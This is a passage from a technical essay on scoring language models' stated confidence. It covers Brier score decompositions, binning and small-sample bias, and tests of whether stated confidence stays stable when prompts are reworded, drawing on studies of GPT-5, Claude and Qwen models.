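Yates gives the example of two doctors who estimate the chance that patients have a disease. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 and the second 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, and always stating 10% would have scored 0.09, which is better than the doctor did. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had it, and always stating 45% would have scored 0.2475, slightly worse than the doctor did. Yates concluded that comparisons of skill should leave the uncertainty term out.

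The uncertainty term is the same for all models when they forecast the same events, but not when they rate their own answers, because the base rate is then each model's accuracy. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and always states 90% has a Brier score of 0.09, against Model A's 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated and neither discriminates, so the whole difference comes from accuracy. Ranking models by the Brier score of their stated confidence therefore partly ranks them by accuracy.

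### Resolution and AUROC

Resolution and AUROC both measure discrimination, but they can give opposite results. A forecaster who states 0% for every event that happens and 100% for every event that doesn't has an AUROC of 0, because every event that happened got a lower number than every event that didn't. But the forecaster's resolution equals the uncertainty term, the highest value possible, because all the cases at 0% have outcome 1 and all those at 100% have outcome 0. With a base rate of 60%, resolution and uncertainty are both 0.24, so they cancel and the whole Brier score comes from the reliability term: 1 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 1, the worst possible score.

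The formula for resolution uses the stated numbers only to sort cases into groups, so resolution doesn't depend on which group has the higher number. Yates compares two market analysts. When Analyst A gives a 20% or 70% chance that a price will rise, it rises that often. When Analyst B says 20%, the price always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. Yates thinks a smart investor should prefer Analyst B. That is right if the investor has seen B's record and expects it to continue, but a new client who took B's numbers at face value would do badly.

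Yates also describes an analyst who uses only even multiples of 10% (0%, 20%, 40% and so on) before the market rises and only odd multiples before it falls. This analyst has perfect resolution too. If the analyst uses all eleven numbers equally often, the AUROC is exactly 0.50, the same as for guessing.

These cases are unlikely in practice, since a model's accuracy usually rises, at least roughly, with its stated confidence. Resolution and AUROC more often disagree because of the base rate, which affects only resolution. If Model B kept stating 95% for the same shares of its right and wrong answers, its AUROC would be 0.81 at any accuracy. But its resolution would fall from 0.09 at 60% accuracy to 0.015 at 90%. Dividing by the uncertainty term, which is the highest possible resolution, narrows this gap but doesn't close it, giving 38% at 60% accuracy and 16% at 90%.

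### The terms as differences between scores

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) explains the three terms more simply, using the Brier scores of three forecasts for the same cases: the stated probabilities, the recalibrated probabilities (each stated number replaced by the outcome frequency in its group), and the base rate.

reliability term = score as stated − score after recalibration

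resolution = score of the base rate − score after recalibration

uncertainty term = score of the base rate

Model B's Brier score is 0.3025, and recalibration would lower it to 0.15. The reliability term in the table, 0.1525, is the size of that improvement. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would score 0.24. The resolution term, 0.09, is how much better the recalibrated model would score than that forecaster.

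Written like this, the identity holds for any scoring rule, recalibration method and benchmark, because it only adds and subtracts the same scores, but the values of its terms depend on those choices. Siegert used 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before, which had a Brier score of 0.139. Recalibrating with five bins gave a reliability term of 0.022 and a resolution term of 0.125, while a smooth curve gave 0.010 and 0.113. With so few forecasts, the bins probably fitted some of the noise.

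Siegert also argues that the base rate is often too easy a benchmark. If Model A stated its true accuracies of 90% on history questions and 30% on chemistry questions, instead of 60% on both, its resolution would be 0.09, the same as Model B's. But if the benchmark were the model's accuracy in each subject, its resolution would be zero, because its stated confidence would only indicate a question's subject, which users can already see.

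One can also ask how much better the forecaster could have done with the information in the questions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the Brier score into the reliability term, a *grouping* term for information that the stated number leaves out, and the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses everything in the question. For Model A's constant 60% on those questions, if the subject were all that mattered, the split would be

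0 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

Recalibration can reduce only the reliability term, which is already zero here. To reduce the grouping term, the model would have to state different numbers for the two subjects. This split is hard to estimate because nobody knows the true probability given everything in a question. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful model's probability instead, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that model.

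### Other proper scores

Nothing in Murphy's idea depends on squaring. For any strictly proper score, let e(q) be the expected penalty of a forecaster who states the true probability q, and let d(p, q) be the extra penalty for stating p instead. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the expected score is always

e(base rate) − average d(base rate, group frequency) + average d(stated probability, group frequency).

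The terms are uncertainty, resolution and reliability, in that order. For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives Murphy's formula. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had already found the general form for events with two possible outcomes, and Bröcker's proof covers any finite number of outcomes.

With the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms), Model A gets 0.673, all of it uncertainty. Model B gets

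0.393 − 0.205 + 0.673 = 0.861.

Again it has the worse total Brier score, but it is the only one with any resolution. Its resolution is 30% of the uncertainty term. Cacioli used this ratio of resolution to uncertainty as the information measure for open questions.

Bröcker also worked out when all proper scores must rank two forecasters' resolution the same way. One forecaster is *sufficient* for another if someone who saw only the first one's forecasts could use them, perhaps with some random draws, to produce numbers with the same statistical record as the second one's. Model B is sufficient for Model A, because anyone can reproduce Model A's forecasts by ignoring Model B's number and writing 60%. A sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other under every strictly proper score. If neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, the ranking may depend on the score.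 A sufficient forecaster can still have a worse total score if it is poorly calibrated, as Model B is.

### The covariance form

Yates proposed a split that needs no groups:

Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) + variance of the stated probabilities + (average stated probability − ȳ)² − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is between stated probabilities and outcomes. It equals the uncertainty term multiplied by the difference between the average number for cases with outcome 1 and the average for cases with outcome 0. Model B's average confidence is 92.5% for right answers and 86.25% for wrong ones, so the covariance is 0.24 × 0.0625 = 0.015, and

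0.24 + 0.0025 + 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.3025.

Unlike resolution, the covariance shows whether forecasts rise or fall with outcomes, and it is negative for a forecaster who is always exactly wrong. Yates asked 38 people at two universities in Michigan to forecast 20 basketball games. Seven of them had negative covariances, though with so few games none was clearly different from zero. Only nine scored better than they would have by always giving the home team a 65% chance, the rate at which home teams actually won.

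The covariance also depends on how far apart the stated confidences are. Model B's covariance is small mainly because its two confidences are only ten points apart. It would be six times as large if the model stated 90% and 30% instead. Recalibration can therefore change the covariance, but it doesn't change resolution as long as it doesn't merge groups.

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites the formula as three terms that can't be negative. They measure how far the spread of the forecasts is from the spread of the outcomes, how far the correlation falls short of perfect, and how far the average forecast is from the base rate. For Model B they are 0.194, 0.019 and 0.09. The first term is large because Model B states a narrow range of numbers, but not all of this term is a fault. Outcomes are all zeros and ones, so an honest forecaster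 who is unsure will always state numbers with less spread than the outcomes. Even after perfect recalibration, Model B's first term would be 0.036, and spreading its numbers further to remove it would make the Brier score worse.

### When binned terms don't add up

Murphy's identity is exact only if all cases in a group have the same stated probability. Many researchers instead sort the cases into bins and use the average probability in each, and the three terms then usually fail to add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found the missing pieces:

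Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty term + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance is the average squared distance between each stated probability and its bin's average. The within-bin covariance, which is defined with a factor of 2, measures whether higher stated probabilities within a bin go with outcome 1.

With five bins of equal width, both of the confidence levels that Model B states fall between 80% and 100%. Its average confidence in that bin is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, so the reliability term is 0.09 and the resolution is zero. With the uncertainty term of 0.24, these give 0.33 rather than the actual Brier score of 0.3025. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0025 and subtracting the within-bin covariance term of 0.03 accounts for the difference. Five bins would hide all of Model B's discrimination, and this could easily happen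 when confidence is saturated.

The error can also be large with real data. For 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, Stephenson and colleagues found that with few bins, the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. They recommend counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which then depends much less on the number of bins. Siegert, who uses score differences, counts them as part of reliability instead. Model B's true resolution is 0.09, but in the example with five bins, the first approach gives 0.0275 and the second gives zero. Giving each stated number its own bin avoids the problem.

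### Noise in the terms

Small samples distort the terms even without binning. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual estimates are too high on average for reliability, too low on average for uncertainty, and can be off in either direction for resolution. The chance variation that inflates the ECE also inflates the reliability term and makes the groups look more different from each other than they are.

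Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and assigns each of ten confidence values to ten randomly chosen answers. Its true resolution is zero, but its measured resolution would average about 0.022, almost a quarter of Model B's.

Ferro and Fricker proved that no split of this kind can be free of bias, but they found one with smaller biases. It uses the simple correction for squared gaps, averaged over all cases, and a similar quantity for the whole set:

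c = Σ (n_b/n) × ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)

u = ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The correction subtracts c from both the reliability and resolution terms, and adds u to both the resolution and uncertainty terms. These changes cancel, so the three terms still combine to give the same Brier score. For Model B, c is 0.0031 and u is 0.0024, so the corrected reliability is 0.149 and the corrected resolution is 0.089. The correction is small because the model states only two different confidence values. A corrected term can be negative when its true value is close to zero.

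Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated trials of 250 forecasts each, with six distinct forecast probabilities. The true reliability term was 0.034 and the true resolution was 0.029. The usual estimates of both were too high by 0.003 on average. The corrected estimates were too low on average, by 0.001 for the reliability term and 0.0003 for resolution. But the correction did not reduce the variation between trials, which had a standard deviation of about 0.012 for the reliability term and 0.008 for resolution. With a few hundred questions, random variation is therefore a bigger problem than bias, and a small difference in resolution between two models may be due to chance.

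*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the bias also makes recalibration look better than it is, because the usual terms are calculated with the same cases for choosing the new numbers and for testing them. It recommends better estimators for both the Brier and the logarithmic score. If Model B's true accuracies are 90% and 30%, someone who estimates them from 50 answers each should expect a Brier score of about 0.153 on new answers, compared with 0.147 on the answers used for the estimate.

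The problem becomes severe when stated numbers rarely repeat. If every case has its own number, each group contains one case, the group's observed frequency is 0 or 1, and "recalibration" predicts every outcome perfectly. Resolution then equals the uncertainty term even if the numbers are random. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits a model might write creates this risk, because it can turn a dozen confidence values into hundreds.

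### A version without chosen bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*) propose recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The score differences then give a miscalibration term and a discrimination term, neither of which can be negative. The Brier score is exactly the miscalibration term minus the discrimination term plus the uncertainty term. If the observed frequency of correct answers never falls as the stated probability rises, as with Model B, the miscalibration and discrimination terms equal Murphy's calibration and resolution terms.

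The two versions differ when the frequency of correct answers falls as stated confidence rises. The third model in the discussion of bins was right more often at 90% than at 95%. Its reliability term in Murphy's version is 0.0175 and its resolution is 0.0184. The isotonic version pools the answers at 90% and 95%, which lowers both terms by 0.0053, to 0.0122 and 0.0131. If a forecaster is always exactly wrong, the isotonic version pools all the forecasts, and its discrimination term is zero, while Murphy's resolution is at its maximum. In this respect, the discrimination term is closer to AUROC than to Murphy's resolution.

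Dimitriadis and colleagues demonstrated the method on 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger. For one type of forecast, the calibration plot changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins. Their table of isotonic terms also contains a real counterpart to Model B:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
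| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of one of the world's best weather models, had a worse Brier score than always stating the base rate. But it discriminated better than forecasts based on past rainfall records, even though those had a better Brier score. With only 86 days of data, the discrimination term can be too high, because the isotonic regression curve is tested on the same cases it was fitted to. Even random numbers will usually get a discrimination term above zero. Fitting the curve on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half avoids this, although the terms can then be negative.

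### Stated confidence against agreement among answers

Ghosh and colleagues applied Murphy's split to three confidence signals from five small Qwen2.5 models. They tested the models on six question sets, three about facts and three of mathematics problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, which they call cells, had 500 questions, and they set aside 100 of these for the final test.

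Stated confidence was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", each with a fixed probability. The team also used agreement among ten sampled answers and a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers. They had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. They then recalibrated the signals separately in each cell.

Only 10 of the 30 cells had usable values for all three signals, which left 842 test questions. The models got 28.15% of them right, so the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. The last column of the table is the sum of the three terms.

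| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Sum of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 | 0.1724 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 | 0.1529 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 | 0.1466 |

Agreement is 0.006 worse than stated confidence on calibration but 0.032 better on resolution, so it has the better Brier score. Its resolution is 31% of the uncertainty term, compared with 16% for stated confidence. In nine of the ten cells, recalibrated stated confidence never went above 50%.

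The sums are slightly higher than the printed Brier scores. The gap is 0.0011 for stated confidence, which is too large to be rounding. The likely cause is binning, because Ghosh and colleagues computed the reliability term and the resolution with ten bins, but the Brier score uses each probability as it is. Recalibrating in every cell turned five labels into many different probabilities, so several of them shared a bin. Sums that are too high, as in the example of Model B with five bins, suggest that higher probabilities within a bin went with more right answers. Counting the gap as resolution, as Stephenson and colleagues recommend, raises the resolution of stated confidence to 0.0327 and that of agreement to 0.0638, which is still almost twice as much.

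The calibration figures don't show that the models' own words were well calibrated, because the team had already adjusted the numbers to match past accuracy. With 842 questions and ten bins, even perfect calibration would give a reliability term of roughly 0.001 to 0.002 by chance. The 0.0017 for stated confidence is in that range, while the 0.0081 for agreement is clearly above it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that ten samples give too coarse a measure, often near one extreme or the other.

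Recalibrating by cell also lets differences between the cells count as resolution. If a model gave the same label to every question in a cell, recalibration would turn the label into the model's accuracy in that cell. The pooled data would then show some resolution, even though the label did not separate right answers from wrong ones within any cell. This effect appears to have been large. Recalibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected how hard each cell was. Using the accuracy in each cell as the benchmark would remove this part of the resolution. Since all the signals share it, the advantage of agreement within a typical cell is probably more than twofold.

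The ten cells may also make stated confidence look better than it is, because the team excluded it from any cell where the model used fewer than three different values. That rule entirely removed the 7-billion-parameter base model, which used almost only "certain" and "no idea". The difference in ECE is also less certain than the difference in resolution. In the analysis the team planned in advance, which used every test question available for each signal, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and these differences could have been due to chance.

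The labels barely correlated with the numbers the same models gave on a 0–100 scale, so the result may not hold for numerical confidence. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

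## Testing whether the number changes when the prompt is reworded

The scores described so far don't test whether the stated number depends on the prompt's wording. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 60% when the prompt asks how likely the event is, and at 80% when the prompt asks for its probability. The model's Brier score then depends on which prompt the researcher used. *Wording stability* is how little the stated number for one case changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

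A wording that raises every stated confidence by ten points changes calibration but not discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. A wording that raises some confidences and lowers others can change both. A good test separates these two effects from each other and from random variation between samples.

### How to run the test

1. Write several wordings, perhaps five or ten, and check that they mean the same thing.
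2. If the number is about the model's own answer, get the answer once and show the model that same answer with every wording of the request for confidence.
3. Send each wording several times, each time in a new conversation and with the same settings.
4. For each case, compare the spread of the replies to one wording with the spread of the averages between wordings.

Holding the answer fixed matters because a model should often state a different confidence when it gives a different answer. If it answers "Paris" with 95% confidence under one wording and "Lyon" with 60% under another, the lower number may be appropriate. Forecasts of events don't have this problem, since the outcome is the same whatever the model replies.

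The repeated replies show how much the number would vary anyway. Averaging them reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the spread between wordings needs a correction:

wording variance = variance of the wording averages − (variance within a wording) / (replies per wording).

Suppose three wordings give average stated confidences of 60, 70 and 80 over five replies each, and replies to the same wording have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the three averages is 100 (dividing by n − 1 = 2). Noise accounts for 100/5 = 20 of that, which leaves 80 for the effect of wording, or a standard deviation of about 9 points. With one reply per wording, the expected variance would be 80 + 100 = 180, and more than half of it would be noise.

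This estimate is rough for a single case and can be negative, so averaging the variances over many cases is better. To test whether noise alone could explain the result, one can randomly shuffle each case's replies among the wordings and recompute the spread. If the real spread is larger than in nearly all of 1,000 shuffles, noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

Some researchers avoid sampling noise with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes the likeliest token. In principle, repeating a prompt then gives the same reply, so any difference between replies to two versions of a prompt must come from the wording. But greedy decoding can exaggerate a small change. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of writing 85 and a 49% chance of writing 95. If rewording the prompt changes those chances to 49% and 51%, the greedy reply rises from 85 to 95, although the average sampled reply rises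 by only 0.2.

Greedy decoding can also hide a large change. If a model writes either 95 or 60, and rewording the prompt lowers the chance of 95 from 95% to 55%, the greedy reply is still 95, but the average reply drops by 14 points.

### Which part of the prompt to reword

Researchers can reword the task instruction, the request for confidence, the question or the response format. A model's stated confidence may stay the same when one of these is reworded but still change when another is.

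The task instruction tells the model what to do, for example "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question". Rewording it can change the answer and therefore whether the answer is correct. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared prompts that kept the instruction next to the text with one that moved it away. Five small models classified two sets of short texts by topic or sentiment. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points when the instruction was moved away, and it fell in all ten combinations of model and set. A model that kept stating the same confidence would look stable even though it had become up to 47 points more overconfident.

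The request for confidence may ask for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty". If the model has already answered the question, rewording this request doesn't change the answer, so this is the cleanest test of whether the number depends on wording. The response format includes the scale and whether the model replies with a number, a verbal label or a decision. Replies in different formats usually have to be converted before they can be compared, and the conversion can introduce differences.

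The question itself is the hardest part of the prompt to reword, because small changes can alter its meaning. *Calibration Is Not Enough* keeps the question fixed for this reason, and lists as a limitation that bolder rewordings are hard to write without changing the meaning. The other tests discussed below also keep the question fixed, so they can't show whether the stated confidence changes when two users ask about the same event in their own words, which is probably the most common kind of rewording in practice.

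### When a paraphrase is a different question

Two wordings describe the same event only if the same facts would always give both questions the same answer. "Will the government fall before March?" and "Will the prime minister leave office before March?" fail this test, because a prime minister can resign while the governing party stays in power. "By March" also differs from "before March" if the reader takes "by March" to include part of the month. A model may be right to give different numbers for such pairs. Much of this ambiguity goes away if every version of the question includes the rule for deciding the outcome.

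A paraphrase can also add information. "Will the embattled government finally fall before March?" has the same outcome as "Will the government fall before March?", but it suggests that the government is in trouble, so a forecaster who knew little else would have reason to raise the number.

A request for "certainty" about an event is ambiguous because it could refer to the strength of the evidence or to the probability. For example, someone can be very certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Asking how certain the model is that its answer is correct is clearer, though it may still differ somewhat in meaning from asking for the probability that the answer is correct.

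Telling a forecaster that the Brier score will apply shouldn't change an honest probability, because the score is proper. But a model may have interpreted the original request differently, for example as asking for a cautious warning to a doctor. If its number changes when the prompt mentions the score, the change could reflect instability or a better understanding of what the researcher wants.

To check that two wordings ask the same question, researchers can show them to people who haven't seen the model's numbers and ask whether any set of facts would call for different replies. Pairs that these people disagree about are best left out. Asking for the chance that an event will *not* happen is a separate test, of whether the model's probabilities are coherent.

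### What disagreement between wordings costs

Suppose K wordings produce the numbers p₁ to p_K for one case with outcome y, and let m be their average. The error of each number is the sum of two parts:

p_k − y = (p_k − m) + (m − y).

As in Murphy's derivation, the cross products cancel when one squares this and averages over the wordings, because the deviations p_k − m add up to zero. What remains is

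(1/K) Σ (p_k − y)² = (m − y)² + (1/K) Σ (p_k − m)².

The average Brier score across K wordings of a question equals the Brier score of the average stated confidence plus the variance of the stated confidences. The variance is calculated by dividing by K and includes any sampling noise.

For example, suppose a model states 60%, 70% and 80% for three wordings of the same question, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.0967. This is the sum of the squared error of the average answer, 70%, which is 0.09, and the variance of the answers, which is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.0067. If the event doesn't happen, the average squared error is 0.4967, which is 0.49 + 0.0067. The disagreement adds the same amount to the average squared error either way, so one can calculate that amount before knowing the outcome.

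The identity also holds for averages over many cases. Someone who picks a wording at random for each case should expect a score that is worse, by the average variance, than that of someone who asks with every wording and averages the numbers. Averaging may not beat the best single wording. In the example, the wording that gave 80% scored 0.04 when the event happened, much better than the average's 0.09, but nobody could have known in advance that it would do best.

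The variance also limits how much averaging across wordings can improve a model's score. If a model states 95% for every question under every wording, averaging leaves its score unchanged, however bad it is.

### A large test of two kinds of rewording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. It defines

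robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the numbers for one question,

so a score of 1 means that the wording never changed the number.

In the main test, the models answered under ten wordings of the answering instruction, then received a fixed request for confidence. The team used greedy decoding and kept only the wordings that produced an answer with the same meaning as the first wording's answer. Another test varied the request for confidence instead. Its seven versions used three scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or asked the model to choose among 13 verbal expressions by writing one out or giving its letter.

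| Questions | Instruction wordings kept | Robustness, instruction reworded | Robustness, confidence request changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 0.985 | 0.907 | 0.60 |
| PopQA | 64% | 0.984 | 0.895 | 0.66 |
| SciQ | 86% | 0.990 | 0.928 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 88% | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.60 |

The typical standard deviation was about 1.4 percentage points when the instruction changed and 8.7 points when the request for confidence changed.

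The high robustness to the instruction is less impressive than it looks. The team points out that the model gave much the same answer each time and then received the same request, so it was responding to nearly identical text. Excluding the wordings that changed the answer probably also removed many of the questions on which confidence was least stable. If only the first wording is left for a question, the standard deviation is zero and the question is scored as perfectly stable.

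An average can also hide extreme cases. When asked which element, named after figures in Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence under five and 0% under the other five. The standard deviation of those confidence values is 0.5, the highest possible. If 3% of questions had this standard deviation and confidence never changed on the rest, robustness would still be 0.985. The number of questions with large changes, such as more than 20 points, is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

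Robustness to changes in how confidence was requested is lower partly because verbal answers were converted to percentages. The strongest expression, "almost certain", counted as 95%. A model that wrote 100% under all five numerical requests and "almost certain" under both verbal ones would therefore have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, about a quarter of the observed average, without any real change in confidence. The models' numbers agreed better across scales and synonyms than between numbers and words, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular difficulty choosing a verbal expression by its letter.

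The variance identity gives a rough estimate of how much these differences affect the Brier score. An average standard deviation of 0.087 implies an average variance of at least 0.087² = 0.008. Since no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, the average variance is also at most 0.5 × 0.087 = 0.044. Averaging the stated confidence over the seven requests would therefore lower the Brier score by between 0.008 and 0.044 compared with choosing one request at random. For the answering instruction, the reduction would be less than 0.01. The models' Brier scores for stated confidence averaged between 0.17 and 0.59 on the four sets, so most of the error had other causes.

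Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared asking for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 with asking for a percentage. On difficult questions with ten options, the average overconfidence of four small models changed by 0.5 to 9 points. For a fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 60 to 32 points. However, those two figures cover different data, because only one of three question prompts produced enough readable percentages. All five models were badly overconfident with both requests. Similar averages don't prove that the individual numbers were stable, because increases on some questions can offset decreases on others. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend testing at least two requests that differ in scale, grammatical form and output format.

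### Tests on GPT-5 and Claude

The confidence that larger commercial models state seems fairly stable when the prompt changes only slightly. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), in a version that reports experiments from August 2026, compared two prompts for confidence on 100 factual questions. One told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score on the same scale. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models could search the web, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

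With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.79 to 0.90, so the differences between these four results mean little. A constant shift also doesn't affect a correlation. If the second prompt lowered every number by 20 points, the correlation would be 1 but the calibration would be very different. Kale asked for the answer and the confidence together, so some answers may have changed between the two prompts. That would tend to lower the correlation, so the numbers might have agreed more closely if the answers had been held fixed.

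Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the probabilities that models state for events in the world. They gave models evidence about patients and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, such as structural heart disease in someone over 50 with a particular abnormality on a heart trace. The team used four medical tasks with 200 cases each and repeated each case five times. A second prompt asked for the same probability but added that the answer would be scored by squared error. The second prompt isn't a pure paraphrase of the first, though the honest answer to both is the same.

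For DeepSeek-R1, and for GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning effort, the difference between the two prompts was about as large as the variation between repeated replies to the first prompt. The difference was substantially larger for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, and smallest for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are better than they sound, because the comparison uses single replies. For each case and repetition, Yamin and colleagues subtracted one reply to the first prompt from one reply to the second. They then took the square root of the average squared difference. If replies to either prompt have a standard deviation of σ, two independent replies will typically differ by

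√(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41σ

even if the prompts have exactly the same effect. With a standard deviation of 5 points, noise alone would produce a difference of about 7. A difference close to σ therefore gives no sign that the second prompt changed anything. For Llama, only the part above 1.41σ is evidence of an effect. Averaging the five replies to each prompt before subtracting would have reduced the noise to √(2/5)σ ≈ 0.63σ and made small effects easier to detect.

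GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest models in these tests, may not represent later systems. Both tests used only two prompts.

### A number, a label and a decision

Ghosh and colleagues found almost no agreement, but they changed much more than the wording. They asked their five small Qwen2.5 models about the same questions in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five verbal labels
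- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before the experiment, the team decided that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats would count as stable. Rank correlation compares the order in which two formats rank the cases and ignores the size of the gaps. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions.

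Asking for a decision is different from asking for a probability, although the team describes the three prompts as slightly different templates. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points if it answers, so it should answer only if p is above two thirds. An ideal model would answer at both 70% and 99%, and its decisions alone would not show which probability was higher, so some loss of correlation is inevitable.

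That doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the stated numbers and the decisions often contradicted each other. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they passed on 26.8% of the same questions when allowed to. Based on their stated confidence, they should have answered every one. Many of the passes were probably sensible, since the models got most of the questions wrong in the team's main comparison of confidence signals. If so, the decisions contained information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the numbers.

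### Why a saturated model looks stable

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests changed different things and measured stability differently. A standard deviation measures how much the stated numbers move when the wording changes, while a correlation measures whether the differences between questions are preserved. A model that states nearly the same number for every question will have a small standard deviation, but it can still have a low correlation because there are almost no differences to preserve.

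Consider two invented models. One states numbers close to 95% for every question, while the other uses most of the scale.

| | Saturated model | Model that uses most of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between questions | 1 point | 25 points |
| Standard deviation between wordings | 2 points | 8 points |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Share of variance due to the question | 20% | 91% |

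The saturated model is more robust to rewording, but its stated confidence varies more between wordings than between questions. Ranking its answers by confidence would therefore give a largely different order under another wording. The other model's stated confidence changes four times as much between wordings, but its ranking would stay mostly the same.

The data in *Calibration Is Not Enough* fit this explanation. Across all the models and confidence signals in the study, robustness and AUROC had a Kendall correlation of −0.33, which means that when two combinations of model and signal are compared, the one with higher robustness has the lower AUROC about two thirds of the time. Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 or 0.99 and AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.66. A classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of its answer had a lower robustness, from 0.86 to 0.92, but a better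 AUROC on all four sets of questions, from 0.67 to 0.88.

GPT-4o also fits the pattern. Its stated confidence was less robust than the average for all the models (0.962 against 0.986), but its AUROC was higher (0.70 against 0.63). A signal has to vary to discriminate, and a signal that varies has more room to change with the wording, so the pattern doesn't mean that instability improves discrimination.

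Saturation probably explains part of the low correlations in Ghosh and colleagues' test, since 87% of the numbers were between 90 and 100. But the models were also small and the formats very different, and the data don't show how much each factor contributed. Kale found higher correlations using stronger models, two similar requests and a single scale, so those results don't contradict the low ones.

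### Reporting the share of variance due to the question

Reporting the share of variance due to the question alongside the raw spread would reveal this problem. A wording may shift all the stated confidences up or down, so the first step is to subtract each wording's average over all questions from its confidences and report those averages separately. Differences between these averages show how much calibration depends on the wording. The remaining spread is specific to individual questions and can affect discrimination.

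Let V be the average variance of the adjusted numbers for one question across K wordings, dividing by K − 1. The averages for different questions vary partly because of V, so the variance due to the question is

Q = variance of the question averages − V/K,

and the share is Q/(Q + V). With many questions, this is a good approximation. If there is only one reply per wording, V includes sampling noise, and the share describes how much of the variation in a single reply comes from the question. With repeated replies, one can subtract the noise from V first and report it separately.

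The share of variance that comes from the questions is also roughly the correlation to expect between two wordings, as long as their numbers are about equally spread out. Kale's correlations suggest that the questions, together with any changes in the answers, accounted for about 85% of the variance. Interpreting the correlation between numbers and labels in Ghosh and colleagues' test the same way gives about 13%, although the two formats are too different for the figure to be exact. If a model always states exactly 95%, there is no variance and the share is undefined, so the evaluator should report that the number never varied.

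A high share doesn't mean that the numbers are right. A model that reliably states 90% for its wrong answers and 60% for its right ones would have a share close to 100% and an AUROC of zero. The share also depends on the questions, because mixing very easy ones with very hard ones increases the differences in stated confidence between questions and raises the share, even if rewording changes each number as much as before. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same questions and wordings, and to report the AUROC and Brier score for each wording next to the share.

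## Whether a number that depends on wording is a forecast

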